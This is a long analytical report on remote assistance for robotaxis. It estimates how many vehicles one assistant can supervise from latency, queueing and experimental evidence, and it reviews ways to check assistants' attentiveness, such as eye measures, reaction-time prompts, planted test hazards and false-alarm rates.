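| The order reaches the vehicle | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds | Company figures and road tests |
| The vehicle brakes to a stop | About 4 seconds | Moderate braking from 25 mph |

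If the assistant is watching only this car and reacts in two seconds, the car stops about six seconds after the smoke comes into view, having traveled 160 feet. If the assistant is watching ten cars and has just looked away from this one, the car stops after about 38 seconds, having traveled a quarter of a mile. Pulling over would take longer than stopping in the lane, because the car must first find a space.

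### Link delay is the small part

Companies differ in how quickly they can send information between a vehicle and an assistant. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey obtained figures from other companies. Motional's delay is 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant and 80 in the other direction. May Mobility's is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500. Zoox gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds.

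These figures may not all include the time that cameras, screens and vehicle controls take. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the full delay on a parked research car in Luxembourg. They put motion sensors on the car's steering wheel and on a remote one, flashed a light in front of the car's camera, and recorded when the light appeared on the remote screen. Over a commercial 5G network, the image took a median of 190 milliseconds to arrive and the car's wheel took 311 milliseconds to follow the remote wheel, a total of about half a second. The delay over 4G was only slightly longer.

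The network contributed little to this delay. The researchers estimate that the camera and the steering mechanism accounted for nearly 400 of the 500 milliseconds. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) similarly reports a camera-to-screen delay of 150 to 160 milliseconds and a typical 5G delay of 18 to 20 milliseconds. A better mobile connection would therefore save much less time than a faster camera. The steering delay may not apply to a remote stop, since the assistant sends an order to the ADS instead of turning a wheel.

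Delays of this size matter to someone who steers. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) notes that a car at 30 kilometers per hour (19 mph) travels about 1.7 meters before the remote driver sees where it was, and judges its system safe for remote driving only below 20 kilometers per hour. An assistant who orders a stop can tolerate more delay. At 25 mph, a vehicle travels 18 feet during half a second of delay, whereas adding one more vehicle to a rotation of three-second looks can add 110 feet. A regulator could therefore speed up remote stops more by limiting the number of vehicles per assistant than by limiting link delay, as long as the connection holds.

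### Understanding an unfamiliar scene

A remote assistant who is looking at the right video still needs time to understand it. In 2017, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and relative speeds of the surrounding cars. People's accuracy about positions stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds, but their accuracy about speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

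An assistant doesn't always need such a complete picture. Smoke or floodwater across the road may be recognizable at a glance. But the assistant also has to judge whether stopping would be safe, which depends on what is approaching from behind and how fast.

Adding a camera view does not reliably improve an operator's understanding of the scene. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people's situation awareness of a remote driving scene was worse when they had a rear-view feed. In another of her experiments, people made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree video through a headset rather than on a screen. A headset might suit someone helping one car, but it would be awkward for someone watching ten.

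Supervising several vehicles adds the work of switching between them. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper about an interface for drone fleets, describes how operators have to combine separate camera feeds, data panels and maps into one picture. They may also have to rotate a view mentally to work out which way a drone is facing. A robotaxi assistant faces a similar problem when switching from a northbound car on one street to a westbound car on another.

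A vehicle that has already stopped by itself gives the assistant time to understand the situation. In *Investigating levels of remote operation in high-level on-road autonomous vehicles*, Parr, Harvey and colleagues (2024) argue that this is part of the value of a minimal risk condition. They consider it unlikely that a remote operator could understand a collision and do anything useful in the first moments after it. The attentiveness condition is harder to meet when the vehicle is still moving and has not detected a problem, because the assistant then has to stop the vehicle to get that time.

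### Ten vehicles at three seconds each

Consider an assistant who looks at ten vehicles in turn, for three seconds each. A full round takes 30 seconds, so each vehicle goes unseen for 27 seconds at a time. If a hazard arises just after a look ends, a car at 25 mph travels about 990 feet, or 300 meters, before the assistant looks at it again. More generally, with N vehicles and g seconds per look, the longest gap is

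(N − 1) × g

The average wait is shorter, about 12 seconds, because one hazard in ten arises while the assistant is already looking at the right vehicle and the others arise at random points in the gap.

These waits are too long for a collision that develops in three seconds. Nine times out of ten, the assistant is looking at another car when the danger appears. Even if the assistant had only one car, the link delay and a two-second reaction would take 2.5 seconds in total. That would leave half a second of hard braking, enough to slow the car from 25 mph to about 17. A collision that developed in two seconds would happen before the order to brake arrived. A car that relied on remote watching to avoid such collisions would not be safe at any staffing ratio.

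Slower trouble leaves room for a person to help. Let W be the time between the moment when the trouble becomes visible and the last moment when braking would prevent harm, and let R be the time the assistant needs to understand the scene and send the order. To be sure of looking in time, the assistant can watch at most

1 + (W − R)/g

vehicles, rounded down. If smoke is visible 1,500 feet ahead, a car at 25 mph has about 39 seconds before it must start braking. With 7.5 seconds for understanding and link delay, the assistant can watch 11 vehicles. If the trouble is visible for only ten seconds, the limit is one vehicle.

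That calculation assumes the assistant never looks at smoke without noticing it. Suppose each look has an 80% chance of catching the smoke. Allowing time for a second look raises the chance to 96%, but lowers the limit in the smoke example from 11 vehicles to five. Even 96% is optimistic, because an assistant whose mind wanders during one look may still be distracted during the next.

Real assistants would not follow a fixed rotation. They would look longer at a car in heavy traffic and might notice sudden movement on a neighboring screen. This would help with some dangers, but smoke on the horizon or water on a road doesn't necessarily move enough to attract attention. Longer looks would also increase the time between looks at the same vehicle. If an assistant took seven seconds to understand each scene, ten vehicles would leave gaps of more than a minute.

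### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can manage. They estimate it from two quantities. Interaction time is how long the person must spend on a robot each time it needs attention, and neglect time is how long the robot can then operate acceptably without any. While one robot runs alone, the person can attend to others, which gives

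fan-out = neglect time/interaction time + 1

The scanning example is a case of this formula. If a vehicle can safely go unseen for 27 seconds and each look takes three, the fan-out is 27/3 + 1, or ten. If the same vehicles request help once every two hours and each request takes a minute, the fan-out for answering requests is 120/1 + 1, or 121.

The cars in these two examples drive equally well, but the results differ because "neglect" means something different in each. For on-request assistance, neglect time lasts until the vehicle detects that it needs help, while for continuous watching it is the longest an assistant can safely take to notice a danger the vehicle has missed, which doesn't get longer because the vehicle usually drives well. A company that quotes a high fan-out may be right about how many vehicles its assistants can help on request, but that number doesn't measure how many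 they are ready to stop unprompted.

The basic formula also overestimates fan-out because it assumes that vehicles need attention one after another. Two may need it at once, so one has to wait. The assistant also needs time to reorient after each switch. A common correction adds waiting time to the interaction time. If each one-minute request involves another minute of waiting, the fan-out in the second example falls from 121 to 61.

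### Staffing for requests

Queueing theory gives a better estimate for on-request assistance. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies the Erlang C formula, which call centers use to decide how many people they need. The formula gives the probability that every assistant is busy when a request arrives.

The workload, A, is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the length of each in hours. With c assistants, and c greater than A, first calculate

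X = (Aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − A)

The probability that a new request has to wait is then

X/(1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X)

Zoox could initially operate 50 robotaxis under NHTSA's letter. If each requested help once every two hours, for an average of two minutes, the fleet would make 25 requests an hour. A would then be 0.83, meaning that an average of 0.83 people would be busy with requests at any moment. The request rate and duration are invented because the companies do not publish theirs.

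| Assistants | Chance that all are busy | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 25% | 25 seconds |
| 3 | 6% | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 1% | Less than half a second |

One assistant would have enough time to answer every request, but the cars would wait ten minutes on average. Three assistants would answer requests within seconds, but all three would be busy for about three and a half minutes in every hour. If an assistant who is helping one car is not "prepared" to stop another, this company would breach the attentiveness condition nearly four times an hour.

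Larger teams are more efficient because a lull in one part of the fleet can offset a rush in another. With 500 cars and the same rate of requests per car, 14 assistants would keep the chance of a wait at about 5%. Each would support about 36 cars, up from 17 in the smaller fleet. A fixed legal ratio such as China's is therefore a poor fit for on-request assistance, because it doesn't account for team size or how often the cars need help.

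Goodall estimated that 19,072 remote operators, working shifts, could support all driving in the United States, or about one for every 600 vehicles on the road at a given moment. He assumed that a vehicle would request help once per 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, and that each request would take five minutes. That request rate is probably too low, because Waymo's cars also contact assistants when they could proceed without help.

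Goodall's main concern was that many vehicles might need help at the same time. By his estimate, Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at a typical moment, nearly eight times the number of operators he calculated the whole country would need. The Erlang C formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but they don't when a power failure or a street closure affects many cars, as in San Francisco in December 2025.

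For example, if ten cars reach the same closed street at once and each needs two minutes of help, three assistants take eight minutes to clear the queue, and the last car waits six minutes for help. For those six minutes, nobody is free to look at the other 40 cars, although the day's average workload hardly changes.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) develops a staffing method for requests that arrive in batches. In the paper, a batch comes from a single vehicle, which sends several simulated versions of the road ahead to different people for advice. The same mathematics applies to a burst of requests from many vehicles. If requests keep an average of five assistants busy, the number needed has a standard deviation of 2.2 when requests arrive singly and 5.2 when they arrive in groups of ten. A company that receives requests in batches therefore needs many more people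 in reserve. Daw and colleagues still found remote support much more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

A backlog can also slow down the people clearing it. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) includes a case with only three remote drivers for every ten trucks, in which drivers under this pressure take longer to take over each truck. The ratio does not carry over to robotaxis, because remote driving occupies a person for much longer than a quick approval does. But an assistant who hurries from one unfamiliar scene to the next could slow down in the same way.

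### An experiment with three to nine vehicles

Bogg and Birrell's experiment at Coventry University in England is the most useful evidence on fleet size because it separated watching vehicles from helping them. Earlier studies had often combined the two jobs and produced estimates of two to 12 vehicles per person. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports how 24 participants performed when they only watched.

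Each participant supervised fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. The vehicles appeared as forward-facing videos of simulated drives around Coventry, side by side on a 50-inch screen. Each video had a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary, a message explaining why it had stopped and a colored border indicating risk. The vehicles often stopped for ordinary reasons, such as traffic lights. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle also made a longer stop that might require help, such as staying put after a light turned green. The participant had to identify stuck vehicles and assign them to an imaginary colleague.

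Bogg and Birrell measured performance, workload, situation awareness and decision quality. Situation awareness was highest with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. Participants could manage nine for short periods without a significant loss of performance. With only three, they tended to micromanage and often handed over vehicles that did not need help. Birrell recommended five in a Coventry University announcement, saying this was enough to be efficient "without overwhelming the human operator".

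The result with three vehicles suggests that fewer vehicles are not always safer, because an assistant with too little to do may order unnecessary stops, which carry their own risks. However, participants in this experiment could hand over a vehicle without consequences for themselves or anyone else. A real assistant who had to explain each needless stop to a manager might be less eager to order one.

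Five to seven is probably an upper estimate for the attentiveness condition. The participants had to notice that vehicles had stopped, whereas the condition requires an assistant to notice that a moving vehicle should stop. The participants' task was easier because a stationary vehicle with a running timer beside it is fairly conspicuous and will usually still be there half a minute later. With nine vehicles, a possible problem occurred about every 67 seconds, so participants also had little time to become bored. They worked for 15 minutes at a stretch, which is too short for much of the vigilance decrement to appear. Training might compensate for some of this, but the experiment did not test trained staff.

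### What alerts can and cannot do

The same experiment also tested alerts. A vehicle's border normally turned amber after it had been stationary for ten seconds, but the researchers left out this alert in the final event for one vehicle in each trial. Bogg and Birrell reported in 2026 that participants intervened more often without the alert, whether or not the vehicle seemed to need help. The researchers had expected participants to miss more problems.

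The amber border therefore reduced needed interventions as well as needless ones. In signal detection theory, this looks more like a stricter criterion for intervening than a better ability to recognize trouble. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the alert reassured people because the vehicle seemed aware of its situation. That reassurance is helpful when a car is waiting for a slow passenger, but dangerous when the car has misjudged its situation.

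Participants also relied heavily on the vehicle's own messages. They intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Relying on these messages is efficient if they are correct, but the reason to have someone watch unprompted is to catch the cases in which they aren't. A company that tests its assistants only with events that the vehicle reports correctly would not discover this weakness.

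Better displays can still help. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual, touch-based and combined interfaces for people who monitored automated ground and aerial vehicles. Touch-based signals, with or without visual ones, improved situation awareness over visual signals alone and did not increase workload. The researchers measured awareness by having participants rate their own understanding in a questionnaire, so the result does not establish that participants detected more hazards. An alert also helps only if some system has recognized the hazard.

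### Helping one vehicle while others wait

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested the other half of the job, helping vehicles that have requested it. They had 23 people guide one to four simulated vehicles through highway road works. All the requests in a trial arrived together, and participants had two minutes to resolve them. Participants used three methods in turn: choosing among paths that the system proposed, placing a series of points for the vehicle to follow, or drawing the path with a mouse.

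When participants faced more simultaneous requests, they left more of them unresolved, neglected vehicles for longer and had a higher workload. On a 20-point scale, average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. The method of helping also made a large difference, as participants left the fewest vehicles waiting when they chose among proposed paths and did worst when they had to draw the paths, especially with four requests. In fan-out terms, choosing a proposed path shortens the interaction time, so one person can help more vehicles.

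Colley and colleagues concluded that people can handle several requests at once, though not as well. The participants were novices aged 18 to 28, and the simulation had no link delay, so the exact numbers would differ in a robotaxi center. Eye tracking showed that participants looked mostly at the vehicle they were guiding and rarely at the list of waiting requests. Some wanted the screen to switch automatically to the most urgent case. If people neglect vehicles that have already requested help, they are even less likely to notice one that has not requested it.

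A company could avoid this conflict by giving the two jobs to different people, as in the Coventry experiment. One person would watch, and another would talk to riders and approve paths. This would protect the watcher's attention, but the watcher's job would be more monotonous, and they would need regular relief.

### What "prepared" could mean at each fleet size

How hard it is to be prepared to stop "each Vehicle" depends on how many vehicles each person is responsible for. The table assumes that the person looks at each vehicle in turn for three seconds and that the vehicles travel at 25 mph.

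| Vehicles per person | Longest time unseen | Distance traveled unseen | What the person could be ready to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Notice and stop for trouble that develops over several seconds |
| 3 | 6 seconds | 220 feet | Much the same with a short delay, but with a risk of needless stops |
| 5 | 12 seconds | 440 feet | Notice trouble that stays visible for about 20 seconds, or 35 to allow a second look |
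| 9 | 24 seconds | 880 feet | Notice slow trouble, perhaps only during short surges |
| 30 | 87 seconds | 0.6 miles | Notice trouble that lasts for minutes, such as a rider in distress in a parked car |
| 50 | 147 seconds | 1 mile | Stop a vehicle after an alarm or a call |

*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* notes that some commercial models have one remote person supervising more than 30 vehicles. With that many vehicles, "prepared" can mean that the person is awake, has a working stop control and will use it promptly when someone else raises an alarm. It can hardly mean that the person will notice trouble unprompted while a vehicle is still approaching it. The first reading of NHTSA's condition describes a useful duty, but it is the less demanding of the two.

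One person can supervise many more machines when nobody expects them to protect each one. *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (Mobility Engineering, 2024) describes research involving Oregon State University in which one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots without an excessive workload. A manageable workload doesn't show that the supervisor would notice a robot heading into danger. A swarm can also keep working after losing a robot, whereas any robotaxi may have people inside.

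The stricter reading would be expensive for a large fleet. At five vehicles per person, 2,500 robotaxis on the road at once would need 500 watchers on duty. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of more than 3,000. A company could use fewer watchers by monitoring only the vehicles at greatest risk, such as those near a reported fire or in heavy rain. But it would then depend on software or outside reports to choose the right vehicles, and nobody would watch the rest.

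The number of vehicles also matters after the assistant has noticed the trouble. An assistant who has to stop cars one at a time could be ready to stop any one of 50 cars but not all of them. If an earthquake made it necessary to stop all 50 and each order took five seconds, the last car would receive its order after more than four minutes. A single command that stops every car in an area would remove this delay, but it could also leave dozens of cars blocking streets that emergency crews need.

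## How can attentiveness be monitored?

A company can check fairly reliably whether a remote assistant is awake, and very reliably how quickly the assistant answers a request. It cannot directly observe whether the assistant is paying attention to the vehicles. A camera can show that someone's eyes are open and pointed at the screen, but people in that state still miss large, obvious things. The company can get better evidence by giving assistants something to notice and recording whether they act on it.

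Regulators have mostly left the choice of method to the companies. Condition 17 in NHTSA (2025) required Zoox to monitor its assistants regularly, but the published text did not specify how. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), a German proposal for common terminology, mentions systems that monitor operators' fatigue as a possible part of a control center's safety arrangements.

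### Before the shift

The easiest check is to ask how much an assistant has slept. In 2005, Drew Dawson and Kirsty McCulloch proposed a rule for shift workers. A worker needs at least five hours of sleep in the past 24 hours and 12 in the past 48. By the end of the shift, the worker should not have been awake for longer than they slept in those 48 hours. Someone who slept six hours on each of the past two nights and woke at 6 a.m. would have to finish by 6 p.m., so a 12-hour shift that began at 7 a.m. would break the rule in its last hour.

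The rule depends on assistants answering honestly about their sleep, but an assistant who loses a day's pay for admitting to a bad night has a reason to overstate how much they slept. A wrist sensor that records movement gives a more objective estimate of sleep, but the assistant has to wear it at home.

A reaction-time test is harder to fake. In the psychomotor vigilance test, which usually lasts ten minutes, signals appear at unpredictable intervals and the person presses a button in response to each one. Testers count lapses, which are typically responses slower than half a second. The test is sensitive to lost sleep, but *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) points out that it interrupts other work. It therefore suits the start of a shift or the end of a break, though a good score then is weak evidence that the person will be attentive hours later.

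A breath test measures someone's current alcohol level. A urine test for drugs mostly detects traces of past use, which can remain for days after the effect has worn off. It therefore deters drug use better than it identifies someone who is impaired now. Even if a company tests a random 45% of its assistants every quarter, as Waymo does, about 9% will go a whole year without a random test.

### Eyelids and gaze

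Cameras can be used to check for sleepiness throughout the shift. The best-established measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that a person's eyes are more than 80% closed. Many researchers exclude ordinary blinks, because the sign of drowsiness is a slow closure in which the eyelids stay down. PERCLOS also rises when sleepy people miss sounds, so it reflects reduced alertness as well as blocked vision.

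Walter Wierwille and colleagues developed PERCLOS for drivers in 1994. Four years later, David Dinges and colleagues kept ten adults awake for 42 hours and found that PERCLOS tracked their lapses on the reaction-time test more accurately than blinks or brain waves did.

PERCLOS works less well for people who are only somewhat tired. Abe describes a driving simulator study of 41 adults in which losing two or four hours of sleep did not change PERCLOS. Age also matters. After 29 hours awake, PERCLOS rose as expected in drivers aged 21 to 33 on a closed track, but not in drivers aged 50 to 65, although they drifted more in their lanes. In another experiment, ten people operated a simulated drone after up to 28 hours awake, and PERCLOS again failed to rise as their performance suffered. The instrument may have been at fault, since it also missed the effect on the reaction-time test. These weaknesses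 are serious for a robotaxi company because its assistants are much more likely to arrive after five hours of sleep than after none.

A regulator that set a limit on PERCLOS, the share of time the eyes are closed, would also have to specify how to measure it. Researchers have counted an eye as closed when it is 70%, 75% or 80% shut, and have sampled it from twice to 120 times a second. Glasses, reflections and turned heads also interfere with the measurement. Accuracy falls when the software measures over a shorter period, so an alarm that sounds within seconds would be less reliable.

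Monitoring systems can perform poorly in ordinary working conditions. *Semantically-Enhanced Feature Extraction with CLIP and Transformer Networks for Driver Fatigue Detection* used video from 4,851 freight vehicles whose onboard systems raised an alarm when drivers frequently closed their eyes or yawned. These systems produced many false alarms, so the researchers trained a new model on 25,000 of their clips.

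The same cameras can usually estimate which way the head and eyes point, as *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* explains. This can detect an assistant who is looking at a phone or has left the desk. It is much less useful for detecting one who is looking at the right screen but thinking about something else.

### Looking without seeing

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. The last case contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not notice it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

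The radiologists may have missed the gorilla because they were attending to something else, but people can also fail to respond to a hazard they are supposed to watch for. In a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues, drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues attributed this largely to the drivers' expectation that the car would deal with the problem. A gaze camera would have rated all 21 as attentive. A remote assistant who has watched an ADS drive well for months has even more reason to expect it to handle problems.

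Eye movements contain some information about a person's state of mind. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, 12 people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and had to judge its actions after gaps of 8 to 92 seconds. After longer gaps, they responded more slowly, and before these responses their eyes had moved less and rested longer on each point. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer. A camera might therefore distinguish a bored person from a sleepy one. But predictions from the eye data of whether the next response would be fast or slow were right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

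*Attune* presents a tool that records how a robot operator's gaze shifts among several camera feeds. The operator later explains the shifts, because gaze data alone cannot show whether a glance at one feed was a response to a hazard, part of a routine or idle curiosity. This could help a company arrange its screens or train its staff, but it is too slow to raise an alarm.

### Heart and brain

Heart rate variability is the variation in time between heartbeats, which changes as people become drowsy. Duverger, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Vigilance While Driving*, kept 12 healthy young adults awake through a 30-hour laboratory protocol and had them drive a simulator every two hours. Software using five-minute stretches of heart data distinguished rested from tired drivers with more than 85% accuracy, even for people whose data it had not been trained on. However, the researchers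 compared only the first drive with the last, when participants had been awake for at least 22 hours, so the result doesn't show that the method can detect an assistant becoming drowsy after lunch.

Electrodes on the scalp measure brain activity more directly. As alertness falls, slower rhythms called theta and alpha waves usually grow stronger. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies, of which 20 used brain measures and 17 tracked the eyes. Reported accuracies for classifying a controller's state ranged from 64% to 100%.

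The high figures are hard to rely on. Most studies had 10 to 30 participants, ran in simulators, and trained and tested their software on the same people. Aich and colleagues propose four minimum requirements for live use:

- tests on people whose data the software has not learned from;
- tests during real shifts;
- published rates of detection and false alarms;
- a specified action when the software detects a problem.

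None of the 34 studies met all four criteria. The researchers also found little agreement on whether heart measures should rise or fall as attention declines, so an employer would probably have to calibrate the equipment to each person. The electrodes that give the best signal need gel. Dry ones are more convenient, but their contact with the skin worsens as the wearer sweats over a shift.

### From the driver's seat to a desk

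Many of these methods were developed for drivers, who should usually be looking at the road ahead. Some of them lack an equivalent standard for a remote assistant, who may have several vehicles on display and no single right place to look. Watching one car means neglecting the others. The assistant may also be right to look away from every video, for example to read a map while talking to a rider.

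A remote assistant also produces no steering or lane data, which many driver monitoring systems use. BASt's *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation*, a German federal study of remote driving, recommends regular checks of remote drivers through accompanied drives, simulator tests or records of how well they keep their lane and adjust their speed. Only the simulator test transfers easily to someone who never steers. According to *Early Drowsiness Detection via Second-Order Derivative Analysis of Heart Rate Variability*, EU rules require a car's warning system to activate above 70 kilometers per hour and alert a driver who reaches level 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale. This speed trigger does not transfer to an assistant, who sits in a stationary chair.

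The remote assistant's desk also has advantages. The lighting is steady, the chair doesn't vibrate, the software can record every click, and a colleague can take over within seconds.

The closest research concerns remote air traffic towers, where controllers watch an airport on screens instead of through a window. According to *Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection*, this requires them to combine information from several angles. The paper rejects self-rated fatigue for continuous monitoring because the ratings lag behind the person's state and collecting them can interrupt the work. In a 2026 trial, *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection* tracked participants' eyes with special glasses and recorded their heart activity with a chest sensor while they worked in a simulated remote tower.

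One remote tower study reviewed by Aich and colleagues combined eye and heart measures from 36 participants and reported 83.5% accuracy in detecting fatigue. Performance dropped markedly when the researchers tested the software on people outside its training data. Another study, with 34 participants, explained 78% of the variation in situation awareness from similar measures. This result is promising for a simulator with scripted traffic, but a robotaxi center would have to repeat it with moving street scenes and much rarer problems. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes real-time measurement outside the laboratory as challenging.

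### Response times and prompts

An assistant's work log can help show whether they are attentive, without a camera. When a vehicle requests help, the software can record when the request appears on the screen, when the assistant opens it and when they send the answer. Response time should be measured from when the request appears, so that a long queue or a slow connection isn't mistaken for inattention. An assistant who usually opens a request in three seconds and now takes nine may be tired or distracted.

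Logs still don't record what happens between requests. Aich and colleagues note a similar problem in air traffic control, where records of an incident don't show where a controller's attention was in the seconds before it. Counting mouse movements is a poor measure of attention, because an assistant may have no reason to touch the mouse while watching closely and can jiggle it without watching at all.

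Railways use prompts to check that drivers are attentive. A German train driver typically holds down a pedal and must briefly release it at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a light comes on, a buzzer sounds and the train brakes, all within about five seconds. Some other devices restart the timer whenever the driver uses a control, so they prompt only drivers who appear inactive.

This works well if the driver collapses or falls into a deep sleep. It is much weaker against inattention, because a simple movement repeated thousands of times becomes a habit that needs little thought. A related problem occurs on British trains, where a horn sounds in the cab before a signal that may require braking. Drivers press a button to acknowledge it many times a shift, and some have done so and then passed a red signal. Prompts are also tiring. *Graph-Based Recognition of Simulated Train-Driver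 States From Facial and Upper-Body Keypoints* (2026) describes a train safety system that maintains basic vigilance but burdens the driver mentally and physically.

Prompts also miss most short lapses. If prompts arrive every T seconds and a lapse lasts L seconds, with L shorter than T, the chance that a prompt falls within the lapse is L/T. A prompt every minute would catch a third of 20-second lapses, and a prompt every ten minutes would catch about 3% of them.

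A better prompt is a question that only a person following the vehicles can answer quickly, such as which car is waiting behind a bus. Air traffic researchers measure situation awareness with similar questions, and treat a slow correct answer as a sign that the controller had to look it up. The brief interruption might even help, since short breaks restored performance in some vigilance experiments. But each question takes the assistant's attention away from the road for a few seconds, so a company cannot ask one every minute.

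### Planted dangers

Airports use a test that is closer to the real job. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The software notifies screeners when they flag a test image or miss one. This gives the employer a detection rate measured during normal work, when screeners do not know which bags are tests.

The planted images may also improve performance, because they make targets less rare. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses in later searches where targets were rare. The method works only if the images are realistic and varied enough that screeners don't learn to recognize them.

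A robotaxi company could test attentiveness by adding a phantom vehicle to the assistant's screen and playing a recorded drive in which a danger develops. Adding fake smoke to live video would be unsafe because it would hide the real road. If the assistant ordered the phantom vehicle to stop, the software would record the order without sending it to any real car, then explain that this was a test. Most phantom drives would have to be uneventful, or assistants could recognize a test by the extra vehicle on the screen. The software should also cancel the test whenever a real vehicle needs help. Some assistants might still hesitate when they see a real fire because they suspect a test, so the company should instruct them to order the stop before considering whether the danger is real.

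Of these methods, planting dangers comes closest to testing the stricter reading of NHTSA's condition, because the assistant has to notice trouble unprompted and order the right vehicle to stop. A company would need to report needless stops alongside the detection rate, because otherwise an assistant who stopped every car at the first doubt would get a perfect score.

Collecting enough test results to judge one assistant is difficult. An assistant who meets one planted danger per shift and catches 16 of 20 in a month has a measured rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If the assistant catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. A company can therefore judge a team within weeks by pooling its members' results, but needs months to judge one person fairly.

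### Supervisors and recordings

A supervisor can notice things that software misses, such as an assistant who is upset, ill or unusually quiet, and can ask what is wrong. But watching 15 people do uneventful work is also uneventful, so the supervisor is prone to the same decline in vigilance. It is also hard to tell from across the room whether an assistant is concentrating or daydreaming.

Recordings let a reviewer check the assistant's attentiveness more carefully, though only afterward. The reviewer should watch randomly chosen minutes, including quiet ones, with the recordings of the assistant's screen and face side by side.

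The sample of minutes reviewed has to be fairly large. If reviewers examine n random minutes and find no inattention, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A company would therefore need 150 random minutes with no inattention found to support a claim that assistants are inattentive less than 2% of the time, and even this would show only that the assistants looked attentive.

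### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an assistant is inattentive 2% of the time, and a detector correctly identifies either state 95% of the time. In 1,000 checks, the assistant is inattentive in 20, and the detector raises an alarm in 19 of them. The assistant is attentive in the other 980, but the detector still raises an alarm in 49. Only 19 of the 68 alarms, or 28%, are correct.

The next table applies the same calculation to other detectors, over a shift with 450 minutes of active work.

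| Detector is right, in either state | Share of alarms that are true | False alarms per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 3% | 194 |
| 83.5% | 9% | 73 |
| 95% | 28% | 22 |
| 99% | 67% | 4 |
| 99.9% | 95% | Fewer than 1 |

The accuracy figures in the first two rows come from the autopilot experiment and the remote tower study with 36 participants. Using them here means assuming, probably too generously, that the detectors would do equally well in both states on a real shift. With 70 assistants on duty, even the 95% detector would raise more than three false alarms a minute across the center.

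To reduce false alarms, a company has to make the detector more accurate for attentive people. If the detector caught 99% of inattentive minutes but misjudged 5% of attentive ones, the share of alarms that were true would rise only from 28% to 29%. Requiring two alarms in a row would raise that share to 88% if the errors were independent and each lapse lasted through both checks, but neither assumption is safe. A detector that misreads someone's glasses in one minute will probably misread them in the next. The second check also delays the alarm by a minute, in which a car at 25 miles per hour travels 2,200 feet.

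The share of alarms that are true also depends on how often people are inattentive. In the four-hour drone experiment, participants were distracted almost half the time. If people were inattentive half the time, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be true. A high share of true alarms may therefore mean that the detector is good, or that people can't stay attentive in that job.

### After an alarm

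When an alarm may be false, the best first response is a chime or a vibrating wristband that only the assistant notices. It causes little disruption if the assistant was attentive, and it may be enough to end a lapse. The assistant then acknowledges it by pressing a key, preferably to answer a short question about a vehicle on the screen.

If the assistant doesn't acknowledge an alarm within about ten seconds, the system should hand the work to a colleague. This check keeps most false alarms from causing a handover. If an attentive assistant failed to acknowledge one alarm in 100, the 22 false alarms per shift would cause a needless handover about once every four or five shifts.

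The handover is easy for on-request assistance, because the software can send the next request to somebody else, but it is slower for continuous watching. A colleague who needs seven seconds to understand each scene will take 35 seconds to take over five vehicles. If that colleague is already watching five others, all ten get less attention. A company that relies on continuous watching therefore needs relief staff who have no vehicles of their own.

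Stopping the vehicles should come last. When a train brakes automatically, signals should protect it from other trains, but a robotaxi that stops in its lane has no such protection. If every alarm stopped all five of an assistant's cars, 22 false alarms in a shift would cause 110 needless stops. It would be safer for the cars to decline new trips, and to pull over only if nobody can take responsibility for them within a set time. A car that is carrying passengers and driving normally may be safer finishing its trip.

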